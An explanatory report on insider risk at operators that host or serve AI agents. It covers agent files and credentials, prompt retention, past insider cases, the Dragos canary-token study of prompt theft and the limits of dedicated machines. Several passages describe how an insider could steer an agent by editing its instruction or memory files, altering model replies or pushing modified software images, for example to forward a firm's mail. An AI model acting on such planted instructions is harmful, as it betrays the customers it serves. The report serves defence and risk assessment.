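# Operator-insider risk in hosted and self-hosted AI agents

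## How AI agents are hosted and who can reach them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as mail, files, a browser or a command line. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) defines an agent partly by its persistent memory and partly by how little a human intervenes between its steps. Such a program needs a computer that stays on. This physical or virtual computer, called the agent machine, stores the agent's program, memory files and credentials. The language model often runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the agent machine exchanges text with it over the network.

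An operator is any organisation that runs a layer the agent depends on: a data centre, a cloud company, an agent-hosting service or a model service. Some of an operator's employees can access customers' machines or data as part of their ordinary work. An operator insider is an employee who uses that access against a customer. Much of the published advice on agents deals with outsiders, who have to trick the agent with a poisoned web page or a malicious add-on, whereas an operator insider can use their existing access instead.

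A hypothetical accountancy firm with 40 employees has an agent that reads its clients' mail. The agent holds a bank token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) with read-only access to the firm's accounts, and it can run scripts, for example to match bank entries against invoices. It cannot make payments, but it sees tax returns, payroll lists and whatever else clients attach to their messages.

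### What an agent machine holds

The contents vary by product, but OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can install, is a reasonable example because the project documents its files in detail. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported rapid adoption of OpenClaw after its release in November 2025.

Credentials are the most obvious valuables on an agent machine. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, administrators should assume that anything in the program's state directory may contain secrets or private data. The directory has a configuration file that may include access tokens, a folder with the logins for WhatsApp and other message channels, and databases with the keys for model services and connected tools. At the accountancy firm, the mail login and the bank token would be stored there. OpenClaw can also read and write chats on WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal,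 Slack and several other platforms, so a person who controls the machine can write to people in the agent's name.

The program also saves a transcript of each session, which can include private messages, file contents, command output and passwords pasted into the chat. Any user or process with access to the file system can read these transcripts, and OpenClaw tells administrators to treat disk access as the trust boundary. File permissions keep out other ordinary users of the same computer, but an administrator can override them. Full-disk encryption helps little while the machine is running and the disk is unlocked.

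A separate folder, the workspace, contains the text that shapes the agent's behaviour. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one file for operating instructions, one for the agent's persona and limits, and one for the user's preferences, all of which the program loads at the start of every session. Long-term memory consists of a file of durable facts and decisions plus a daily log. The workspace also has a folder of skills, which are add-ons for particular tasks, and a skill in this folder takes precedence over any skill of the same name elsewhere. Most of this is plain text that anyone with write access can edit. If the accountancy firm has a rule that client documents must not leave the firm, that rule may reach the agent only through a line in one of these files.

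The agent also works in the workspace, so client documents, unfinished spreadsheets and scripts accumulate there. OpenClaw's sandboxes, which are isolated areas for running tools, can hold more copies.

### The layers and the people who work at them

If the accountancy firm pays a company to host its agent, that company's staff are the outsiders with the most direct access to it. The hosting company runs a control plane, the management system that creates, configures, updates, copies and deletes agent machines. The company's engineers write and release the software that goes onto every machine. On-call engineers may log in when a machine breaks, and support staff may look at settings and error reports. Each of these is an access path, a technical way for a person to read or change what is on the agent machine.

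A hosting company usually relies on other companies. Kilo, which sells hosted OpenClaw agents under the name KiloClaw, lists several in its architecture overview. It puts its web application on Vercel and many of its services on Cloudflare, keeps records in a managed database, can run agent machines at the cloud companies Fly and Northflank, and names Sentry, PostHog and Axiom among its monitoring suppliers. Its systems process data including prompts, responses and conversation history, and its operational telemetry can contain identifiers linked to customers. Kilo based the overview on its source code and cautions that the code does not prove which suppliers and settings are live, so customers who want to know have to ask.

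At the cloud company, infrastructure engineers maintain the hypervisor, the software layer that divides one physical computer into virtual machines. Forough and colleagues explain that an operator who controls the hypervisor, the management system and the hardware can read and modify a virtual machine's unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, and access storage snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk. Memory access matters because a credential encrypted on disk normally has to be decrypted in memory before the agent can use it. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep a running program's memory encrypted, is designed to block this access.

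The data centre may belong to the cloud company or to a landlord. Technicians there replace disks and move servers, though they normally have no login to a customer's machine. If an unencrypted disk leaves the building, whoever has it can read its contents.

The model service is separate from this stack. Its staff don't need access to the agent machine to see prompts, because the machine sends prompts to the service. These staff include engineers who keep the servers running and reviewers who may read some of the traffic to look for misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets authorised employees read flagged prompts from secured workstations after a team manager approves the request. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the staff who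 can access prompts may be the cloud company's. For example, Amazon is the data processor when customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock.

Customers who object to stored prompts can ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store the prompts and outputs of a request. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention on its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention on the others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allowed only a small set of approved reviewers to read the material, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Business customers objected, and by September the company had changed course, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, went into public beta on November 23. Anthropic's *Zero data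 retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) quotes customers who will keep the conversation logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic operates the misuse detection.

Providers can still keep some data under zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and has people review them, even for customers with zero retention. The promise also covers only storage, so in ordinary operation the model service still has the readable prompt in memory while the model works on it.

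### Forms of deployment

The operators involved vary by deployment. In a managed deployment, a provider runs the agent machine and its software for the customer. In a self-hosted deployment, the customer administers the agent machine, which it owns or rents. The table lists five common forms of deployment, starting with the one in which the customer runs the least. Mail providers and chat platforms are involved in all five.

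| Form | Who administers the agent machine | Other operators with a route to it | Operators that receive the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared managed service | Hosting company | Cloud company, data centre | Hosting company, model service |
| Managed dedicated machine | Hosting company | Cloud company, data centre | Often the hosting company; model service |
| Self-administered rented machine | Customer | Cloud company, data centre | Model service |
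| Own hardware, outside model | Customer | None, apart from software suppliers | Model service |
| Own hardware, local model | Customer | None, apart from software suppliers | None |

In a shared managed service, many customers' agents run on the same machines and are kept apart by software. Sometimes the model provider is also the host. OpenAI, for example, stores the application state of its agents interface until the customer deletes it, and does not offer zero data retention there. OpenClaw is poorly suited to sharing because its developers assume one trusted operator for each gateway (the process that runs the agent), and it does not try to separate hostile users within a gateway. A host therefore has to give each customer their own gateway and credentials, and preferably their own machine.

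A managed dedicated machine is a virtual or physical machine that only one customer uses. According to Kilo's *Architecture Notes*, KiloClaw works this way, giving each user a machine and a storage volume and encrypting sensitive settings, such as keys and channel tokens, at rest. Kilo's staff still run the control plane, and a cloud company still runs the hardware.

The Bau Lab, a university research group, did not use a hosting company. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents on virtual machines rented from Fly, which the lab starts with a small open tool and a single command. Kilo can also use Fly, so the two arrangements may depend on the same cloud operator, but with Kilo, a hosting company's employees have access too. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* explains a Cloudflare variant in which the agent runs inside a temporary virtual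 machine that disappears when the task ends. Cloudflare's storage keeps the agent's state in encrypted form.

Running the agent on a computer in the accountancy firm's own office removes the cloud company and the data centre from the list of outsiders who could reach it, but software suppliers remain. OpenClaw sends a daily update check to the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the project. The check includes the program's version and a few facts about the computer, and OpenClaw sends the foundation no prompts or keys. The updates deserve more attention because they can bring new code or settings to the agent machine, and anyone who can publish an update can put code on every machine that installs it.

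With a local model, the firm also runs the language model on its own hardware, so it doesn't use an outside model service. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) reported in October that more companies have been turning to open models, whose weights they can download and run themselves, because they want guaranteed control of their data. In this setup, only the firm's own administrators have full access to the agent machine. Client mail and chat messages still pass through the mail and chat providers' servers.

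Self-hosting therefore determines who administers the agent machine, but not who sees the prompts. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the program's own state stays local, but messages to an outside model go to that model's provider, and chat platforms store message data on their servers. Similarly, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's computer but sends all of the user's prompts over the network.

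An agent's prompt contains far more than the question someone typed. OpenClaw adds the standing files from the workspace, up to 60,000 characters by default, or roughly 10,000 words. The prompt also includes the mail the model summarises and the output of the scripts it calls. If a bookkeeper at the accountancy firm asks which clients are late with their papers, the model service receives the standing instructions and the text of many client messages. It doesn't need to receive the bank token, because the program can use a token without including it in the prompt. So a self-hosted agent that uses an outside model can keep its credentials private but still sends out much of what it reads. Backups can also give another company a copy of the agent's memory and instructions, since OpenClaw recommends saving the workspace to a private online repository, for example on GitHub.

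### Reading, taking and steering

A person with access to a machine that runs an AI agent can read its data, take its credentials for use elsewhere, or change the agent's instructions or memory so that it acts for someone else.

An employee of the hosting company who reads the accountancy firm's transcripts learns what clients earn and owe. This is a familiar harm, much like an insider opening a folder on a file server. It can do serious damage, and the firm may never find out. But a copied file doesn't update, so the insider has to come back for anything newer.

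An insider who steals the mail login can keep reading new messages from any computer, perhaps long after leaving the operator. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links, which the insider can use to get into other accounts. The bank token is less useful because it cannot move money, but it shows who pays the firm, how much and when, and a fraudster could use that to write a convincing invoice. The insider keeps this access until the credential expires or someone revokes it, which is one reason Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens and accounts that only the agent uses. The firm has some chance of noticing, because the bank or the mail provider may flag a login from an unfamiliar place.

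Changing the agent's instructions gives no such signal, because the agent does the work itself. Forough and colleagues explain that agents are open to this in a way that conventional services are not, because a language model chooses which tools to use based on the text it receives, whereas fixed code determines how a conventional service handles data. An insider could add one line to the accountancy firm's operating instructions telling the agent to copy any message about a change of bank details to an outside address. If the model followed that line, the agent would copy those messages in every later session, using its own credentials and its usual machine. Microsoft warns that such activity often resembles legitimate automation, and that attackers frequently keep control of an agent by altering its tasks and settings instead of using conventional malware.

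An insider at the model service might achieve the same result without accessing the agent's machine. The agent acts on the model's replies, so anyone who can alter those replies could steer it.

A read-only token also protects the firm's money less than one might expect. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. He pointed out that an intruder who controls the agent also controls what its owner sees, and can filter out messages or change replies before they appear. The accountancy firm's agent cannot pay a supplier, but an intruder could make it show a bookkeeper the wrong account number, and the bookkeeper might then send the payment there. O'Reilly had in mind outsiders, who rely on a customer's misconfiguration to get in, but an operator insider with write access to the machine could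 do the same without one.

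## What an operator insider is, and the record of cases

An operator insider is a person who has legitimate access through an operator and uses it against the customer or without authority. Insiders differ from outside intruders in how they gain access, which determines which safeguards work against each.

Access is legitimate if the operator gave the person the login, the key to the server room or the right to publish updates. An on-call engineer who opens the firm's transcripts out of curiosity acts without authority, even if they never use what they read. A support worker with approval to examine the firm's mail settings might notice a client's tax return while doing so and sell it, using authorized access against the customer. An engineer who deletes the wrong disk is not an operator insider, although breach statistics usually count such mistakes as internal.

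### Other parties who can reach the same data

Another customer on the same hardware has legitimate access only to their own machine. To read the accountancy firm's files, they would have to break through the software that separates the two machines. A dedicated machine removes most of that risk but doesn't reduce the risk from the host's staff.

An outside intruder with a stolen staff password is harder to tell from an insider, because the operator's logs show the employee's name either way. Limits on what a staff account can do restrict both, but background checks and employment contracts work only on the real employee.

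Intruders can also gain an insider's level of access without any employee's password. In November 2026 someone exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, on a server at the hosting company NEAR AI. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder moved from that server into the company's wider infrastructure and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 hosted agents. A dishonest administrator could have taken the same files, but the intruder was not an insider because they had no legitimate access.

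Some companies read customer data as a matter of policy. The reviewers at OpenAI and Microsoft who check flagged prompts have access and authority, so they are not insiders while they do that job. A reviewer who looks up a former partner's prompts becomes an insider. A customer who objects to the policy has to negotiate a different contract or change provider. Requiring staff to get a manager's approval won't help that customer, because the manager wants the review to happen.

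A court can also compel an operator to hand over data, in which case the employee who copies the files is following company instructions given to comply with the court's order. US courts can bar a provider from telling the customer about an order, usually for a limited time. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, orders to American providers also cover data they hold abroad, so they would still cover the accountancy firm's data if it were stored in an American host's data centre in Frankfurt.

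Courts can also change what a provider keeps. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright suit between *The New York Times* and OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until late September. OpenAI said it did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because the company had no stored copies of their conversations. Zero data retention therefore offers some protection against court orders as well as insiders, as long as the provider keeps its promise not to store the data.

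### Earlier cases, including the difficult ones

A 2010 case at Google clearly fits the definition. A site reliability engineer, whose job was to keep Google's services running, used his access to look into the accounts of teenagers he had met through a technology group. The news site Gawker reported that he had read one boy's call logs to learn the name of the boy's girlfriend. Google dismissed him that July after complaints, and confirmed the dismissal when Gawker published the story in September. The company said it was spending more time auditing its logs, but that a limited number of people would always need this kind of access.

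Someone who takes a bribe is still an insider, because the operator granted the access and the bribe only supplies the motive. In 2014 and 2015, people working for Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts, according to US prosecutors. Saudi authorities had also sent Twitter official emergency requests about some of those accounts, so the government was using both legal requests and an insider. Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison that December.

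If an employee sells the password instead of the data, the operator has to deal with both an insider (the seller) and an outside intruder (the buyer).

A support contractor counts as an insider on the same terms as staff because their access comes through the operator, even though they have a different employer. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The theft affected 69,461 people. Coinbase had dismissed some agents in earlier months after its monitoring caught them looking at records without a business reason. It connected those incidents to a single campaign only after the criminals demanded $20 million.

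Dismissed employees whose accounts still work are harder to classify as insiders, because their right to use the access ended with the job. On a literal reading, they are intruders with a valid password. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, which has studied insider cases for more than two decades, counts anyone who "has or had" authorised access as an insider. That reading is more useful for a hosting customer, because the operator created the access and could have closed it.

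A dismissed employee who still has a working account can do damage quickly, as happened at Opexus, a contractor that hosts records software for US federal agencies. On February 18, 2025, Opexus dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in an online meeting. According to prosecutors, the company had cut off Sohaib's access but overlooked Muneeb's account, and within about an hour Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information. Prosecutors say he also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Both brothers were charged in December 2025.

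The definition does not cover a provider's own AI agent with access to production systems, because an agent is not a person. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, had such a case in 2026. Its staff had collected samples of customer prompts for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and that an outsider downloaded the samples. The outsider then tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

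No one at Together AI appears to have misused anything. The agent made a mistake that an employee could also have made, and an outside intruder exploited it. If an engineer told such an agent to search customers' files for gossip, the engineer would be the insider and the agent a tool. If the agent did this without being told to, no person would be the insider, but the customers would be just as exposed. Operators therefore have reason to restrict and log an agent's access as they would an employee's.

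The Google, Twitter, Coinbase and Opexus cases show what people have done with an operator's access to older kinds of service, where the worst result was usually a stolen record. None of these cases involved customers' AI agents. On a machine running an agent, the same people could have taken live credentials and changed what the agent does by editing its instructions.

### The Dragos study

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. *Three breaches, endless leaks*, by its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), describes how the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Many went to inference providers, which are companies that run models, often open ones, and answer requests for a fee. Customers often reach them through a router, a service such as OpenRouter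 that passes each request to one of many providers.

Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are decoy secrets whose use reveals that someone has read the text containing them. Dragos used web links that appeared nowhere else and real access keys to empty, fully logged accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If anyone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from and which model, router and privacy setting that prompt had used (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026).

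The team also mapped the route that requests took. It put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. It also sent slightly broken requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system, which exposes the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way and found a system it could not identify on several hundred of them.

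#### Theft at three providers

Attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest case, Dragos had planted a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October. The thief copied all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos considered it almost certain that the thief had copied those too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

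The thief tested some keys within hours. They used the working ones to list storage folders, search for more secrets and try to create new user accounts to keep their access. Keys planted at two providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that a single attacker had got into both.

#### Sellers who read what they carried

Dragos also examined a marketplace where anyone can sell access to a model and requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and used what they collected. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

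A customer could reach these sellers without visiting the marketplace. One of the keys tried in France had gone through a separate router, whose operator was forwarding some traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator told Dragos that it had stopped.

An earlier study of routers supports the finding. In April 2026, researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, and 17 touched planted AWS credentials, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. Nine injected malicious code, which is worse for an agent because it may run the code it receives. The researchers also set up deliberately weak decoy routers and observed 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on them. In 401 of those sessions, the user had approved all tool use in advance, so no one would have checked an altered command before it ran.

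#### A laboratory that opened the links

A Chinese AI laboratory fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. It did the same for about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the markings seem to have given no protection there. The laboratory also fetched links from prompts sent to American companies that host its models, so customers could not rely on an American host to keep their data from the laboratory.

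Dragos did not name the laboratory in its post. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Dragos identified the Chinese company MiniMax as having exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax responded on November 24. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, the company said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It said that it had recorded only links and network addresses, had since deleted the links and had switched off the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

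In one episode, someone posted the secret link from a prompt Dragos had sent 24 days earlier in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the provider was MiniMax, its log of links would also explain how that person had the whole link. Either way, staff could look up part of a customer's request more than three weeks later.

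#### Which of the findings concern insiders

| Finding | Who obtained the data | Operator insider? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft at three providers | Apparently outside intruders | No |
| Marketplace sellers | People who ran the service themselves | Yes, in an unusual form |
| Undisclosed forwarding by a router | The marketplace's sellers, through the router company's choice | The company, no; a seller who misused the data, yes |
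| Links opened at the laboratory | Automated systems | No, company practice |
| Link posted on Feishu | Probably the provider's staff | Unknown |

The evidence that outsiders committed the three thefts is good but indirect. An employee could have copied traffic as it entered a provider's systems, but would have struggled to do so at two companies at once. The Hacker News and KBY Technologies both describe the culprits as attackers, but Dragos has not published a confirmed account of how they got in.

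The marketplace sellers meet the definition because they handled the requests legitimately and then used the contents against the customers. Unusually, the operator and the insider are the same person. A hosting company can require an engineer to get approval and have a colleague read the logs, but a seller working alone from home has no manager or colleague to provide these checks. The marketplace could exclude such sellers only after finding them.

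Whether the Feishu episode involved an insider depends on whether the staff had the authority to use the stored data as they did. Dragos had already reported part of the link to the provider, so the people in the chat may well have been investigating that report, which would be ordinary work. An employee who used the same data out of curiosity would be an insider. The canary token would have looked much the same to Dragos in both cases, since it records that someone opened a link and from where, but not why.

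The study's clearest evidence of insider misuse comes from very small sellers, and it found no rogue employee at an established hosting company. Its more important finding for this subject is that an intruder can copy customers' prompts for months without the operator noticing, since a company that misses an intruder's copying could also miss an employee's.

### How zero data retention failed

Some of the requests stolen in the Dragos study carried a zero-data-retention setting. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The setting limits only what the provider stores, so an attacker who intercepts a prompt as it arrives can still copy it. KBY Technologies drew the same conclusion from the rejected requests, but noted that Dragos had inferred the cause from a pattern and had not confirmed it.

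Zero retention has a separate weakness when several companies handle a request. The customer agrees on zero retention with the company that receives the request, but that company may pass it on to others, and each company can see the whole prompt and response. Unless they all make the same promise and keep it, the customer's setting covers only some of the companies that handle the data.

Providers' retention promises may not cover every system they run, such as security monitoring at MiniMax. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reported that test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours later, so something must have stored them in the meantime. Together AI's leaked samples came from routine software testing, which can also put prompts in places that nobody associates with customer data.

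OpenRouter responded on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company has not named the three removed providers, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that lost data.

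OpenRouter also plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. Before it restores an endpoint's status, it plans to require assurances and validation. This improves on accepting a provider's written policy, but a canary token only catches people who use what they read, so a provider could pass every test while an employee browsed its logs.

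Customers can reduce their exposure in the meantime. OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to zero-retention endpoints and another that excludes providers that may store data. Opting out of training protects less, because requests can still go to providers that store prompts for other purposes. Dragos recommends choosing providers by name, checking that the settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Sending requests directly to the company that runs the model avoids intermediaries, but that company can still suffer a breach or share data under its own agreements.

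The accountancy firm's most useful precaution is to keep secrets out of prompts. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed, and to revoke any keys or passwords they found in their prompts and outputs. The firm could revoke a mail password in minutes, but it can't revoke a client's tax return, and an agent that reads client mail will keep sending such documents to the model.

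### How often insiders do this

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known statistics on breaches, using cases collected from investigators, insurers and public authorities. In its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, people inside the affected organisation played a part in 35% of breaches, up from about 20% a year earlier. But 73% of those internal breaches were errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The other internal breaches, which include deliberate misuse, made up roughly 9% of all breaches.

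Both figures are shares of known breaches, with no count of the customers or employees who had no breach, so neither gives the chance that a host's employee will read the accountancy firm's agent. They also cover every industry, and the insiders in them are people inside the breached organisation. Someone at a hosting company who reads a customer's files is an insider to the host but an outsider to the customer, and investigators may record the case as either.

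Undetected cases are the larger problem. Any count of insider incidents is a lower bound, because it includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. The insider share of breaches, such as the one Verizon reports, is too low only if insiders escape notice more often than outsiders do. Suppose insiders cause 10 of 100 breaches, and victims notice one in ten of the insider breaches and half of the others. They would record one insider breach and 45 outsider breaches, so the insider share would appear to be about 2% instead of 10%.

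Insiders who only read data are probably harder to notice, because reading removes nothing, the employee's login is valid, and the access often resembles routine maintenance. Outside criminals often demand a ransom or offer the data for sale. The known insider cases also tended to involve something conspicuous. The Google engineer let his victims know what he had seen, Muneeb Akhter deleted databases, and the criminals behind the Coinbase thefts asked for money. An engineer who read the accountancy firm's transcripts once a month and told nobody would probably not be counted in any statistics.

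Canary tokens can reveal some of this reading, and customers can plant their own. The firm could leave a fake cloud key among its agent's credentials and treat any use of it as an incident. An insider who tried the key would be detected, but one who only wanted to know what a client earns would have no reason to use it.

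## Dedicated machines

Hosting companies often promise each customer a dedicated machine, which may mean anything from a compartment on a shared operating system to a server in a locked cage. The choice affects other customers' access much more than staff access.

### What "your own machine" can mean

The cheapest arrangement is a container, a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else it runs. Each container has its own files and network settings, but all the containers on a computer share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and devices. A program that finds a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can break out of its container and reach the others. An administrator of the computer needs only ordinary commands to open any container on it.

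The research firm SemiAnalysis tried such break-outs in 2026 while rating "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a flaw in an Nvidia tool that connects containers to the chips. Just before a container starts, the tool runs a helper program with full administrator rights on the host. Older versions of the helper accepted settings from the container, including one that makes a program load extra code, so a hostile container could make the helper run the container's own code on the host. Nvidia had already published a fix, but the attack still worked at several providers. The host at those providers was itself a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of only that machine, and they did not try to break out of it.

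A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. An intruder has to find a flaw in the hypervisor to reach another customer's machine, and a hypervisor exposes much less to attack than a full operating system does. But customers still share processors and memory chips, and the cloud company's staff still run the hypervisor.

Some customers rent a whole physical server, known as bare metal. It needs no hypervisor, and no other customer's programs run on it. The cloud company still owns the hardware, connects it to a network that other customers use, and passes it to someone else when the lease ends.

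The strongest separation comes from a server that the customer owns and keeps in a locked cage in a data centre. The building's staff supply power and cooling and may hold a spare key for emergencies, but the customer does all the administration, which few buyers of a hosted agent want to do.

| What the customer has | What keeps other customers out | Infrastructure staff who can still get in |
|---|---|---|
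| Container | The shared operating system | Administrators of the host computer |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | Administrators of the hypervisor, storage and control plane |
| Whole physical server | Separate hardware, usually on a shared network | Staff who run the management hardware; technicians |
| Own server in a cage | Separate hardware and a lock | Building staff with a key |

In a managed deployment, the hosting company's own administrators also have access, whatever the hardware.

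### How KiloClaw separates its customers

KiloClaw is a good example because Kilo has published both the service's design and the results of an outside assessment. ClawBeat, a site that carries automated news summaries, reported in September that KiloClaw had closed to new users while existing agents kept running, with no shutdown date (*When to pay for a managed AI agent*, 2026). The software company Anaconda had bought Kilo Code in July, according to ClawBeat's *Is KiloClaw Worth $55/Month After Anaconda's Acquisition?* (2026). A takeover like this can put a new company's staff in charge of machines that customers entrusted to the old one.

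Kilo promised each user a dedicated machine with "no shared infrastructure between users", but the machine was virtual. Kilo's setup guide lists two shared virtual processors and 3 GB of memory, and VentureBeat described the service as a multi-tenant system, in which many customers use the same hardware. That hardware belongs to Fly, which says in *A Public Cloud for Security Nerds* that its customers never share a kernel.

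Kilo counts five layers of isolation, the outermost of which is routing. When a user logs in, Kilo's servers look up which machine belongs to that account and ignore anything in the request that names a different one. A user therefore can't reach someone else's agent by editing a web address.

Kilo also separates customers by creating a Fly application for each one, which contains that customer's virtual machine and disk. A disk in one application cannot attach to a machine in another. Each application has its own encrypted private network, built with the WireGuard protocol, so one customer's machine can't find or connect to another's.

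The virtual machine is the fourth layer. It runs on Firecracker, a compact hypervisor that Amazon developed for its cloud services. If a poisoned web page tricks an agent into running hostile commands, the damage should stay inside that customer's machine. The last layer is a separate encrypted disk for each customer.

In February 2026 the independent assessor Andrew Storms spent ten days testing this design. He drew up a threat model covering 30 threats to 13 assets and reviewed the code for routing, logins, secrets and the creation and deletion of machines. He then ran 35 tests that tried to get past the separation between customers, some using invisible characters or malformed text in the requests. Eight live network tests checked whether machines in separate customer environments could find or contact each other. Storms found no path from one customer to another. Kilo merged ten security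 fixes and seven smaller improvements into its code as a result of his work.

This is a solid result for a ten-day review, and the live tests make it more convincing than a code review alone would have been. But the results in Kilo's summary of the assessment's white paper concern neighbouring customers, hostile input and data deletion. The summary includes nothing about access by employees of Kilo or Fly, though it doesn't list the 30 threats, so some may have involved staff.

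On the day KiloClaw launched, a prospective customer commented on Product Hunt's *KiloClaw* page, objecting that a hosted agent sends private files and behavioural data to "third-party infrastructure" and asking what the company would store and for how long. Kilo replied that it was working on a security white paper. The published summary covers what Kilo encrypts and what it deletes, but not who can read the data before it is deleted.

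The security overview in Kilo's technical documentation goes a little further, mentioning "administrative authorization for restricted operations". This implies that some staff can do things customers cannot, though the overview doesn't name the operations. Kilo also advises security reviewers to check production access, the agents' storage volumes and backups before relying on them. To follow that advice, a customer would have had to ask Kilo directly.

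### Why a machine of one's own does not keep staff out

Customers may still conclude from a design like this that the host's employees cannot see their data. ClawSouls, another host that uses Firecracker, encourages this belief with a table that lists conversations, traffic to the language model and decrypted keys as things the company can't see. ClawSouls also describes separate virtual machines, separate disks and encrypted connections, but these would not be enough to stop the company from seeing them.

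The argument is roughly that only one customer's agent runs on the machine, all the agent's information stays there, and whatever keeps other customers out also keeps staff out, so staff cannot reach that information.

The claim that only one customer's agent runs there is sound for KiloClaw, as long as "machine" means a virtual machine.

Almost any managed agent sends some data off its dedicated machine. KiloClaw's standard setup sends prompts, which contain much of what the agent reads, through a Kilo gateway that serves all its customers. Kilo also keeps encrypted copies of customers' keys in a central database and promises daily backups on its product page. An employee with access to one of these shared systems could bypass the dedicated machine.

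The argument depends most on the idea that barriers between customers also stop staff. Kilo compares its service to a house on its own fenced lot, and other hosts' services to apartments. The comparison is fair, but Kilo and Fly built the barriers, and their staff must be able to change them to run the service. They have at least four ways past them.

#### Memory

An administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's memory, including any password or message the agent is using at the time. A program inside the machine normally could not detect the copying. Firecracker protects the host and its other customers from a hostile virtual machine, but it was not built to protect the virtual machine from the host. Confidential computing is meant to stop the host's administrator from reading the machine's memory.

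#### Disk copies

Backups and snapshots let staff restore a broken machine, but someone could also attach a restored copy to a second machine and read the transcripts there while the firm's agent kept working as usual. KiloClaw allows a disk to attach only within its own customer's application, which stops other customers but would not stop a person with full rights over Kilo's account at Fly, who could start a second machine inside the same application.

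#### Control-plane commands

Staff can also send instructions through the system that manages the machines. According to *Kiloclaw*, an article on Fly's website, Kilo's control plane runs on Cloudflare and has a small stateful program for each customer's agent. This program renews the agent's access tokens and pushes new settings and software images to its machine. Automating updates makes sense because no one could update thousands of agents by hand. But someone who controls the images could also send the accountancy firm a version of OpenClaw that forwards the firm's mail, without logging in to its machine.

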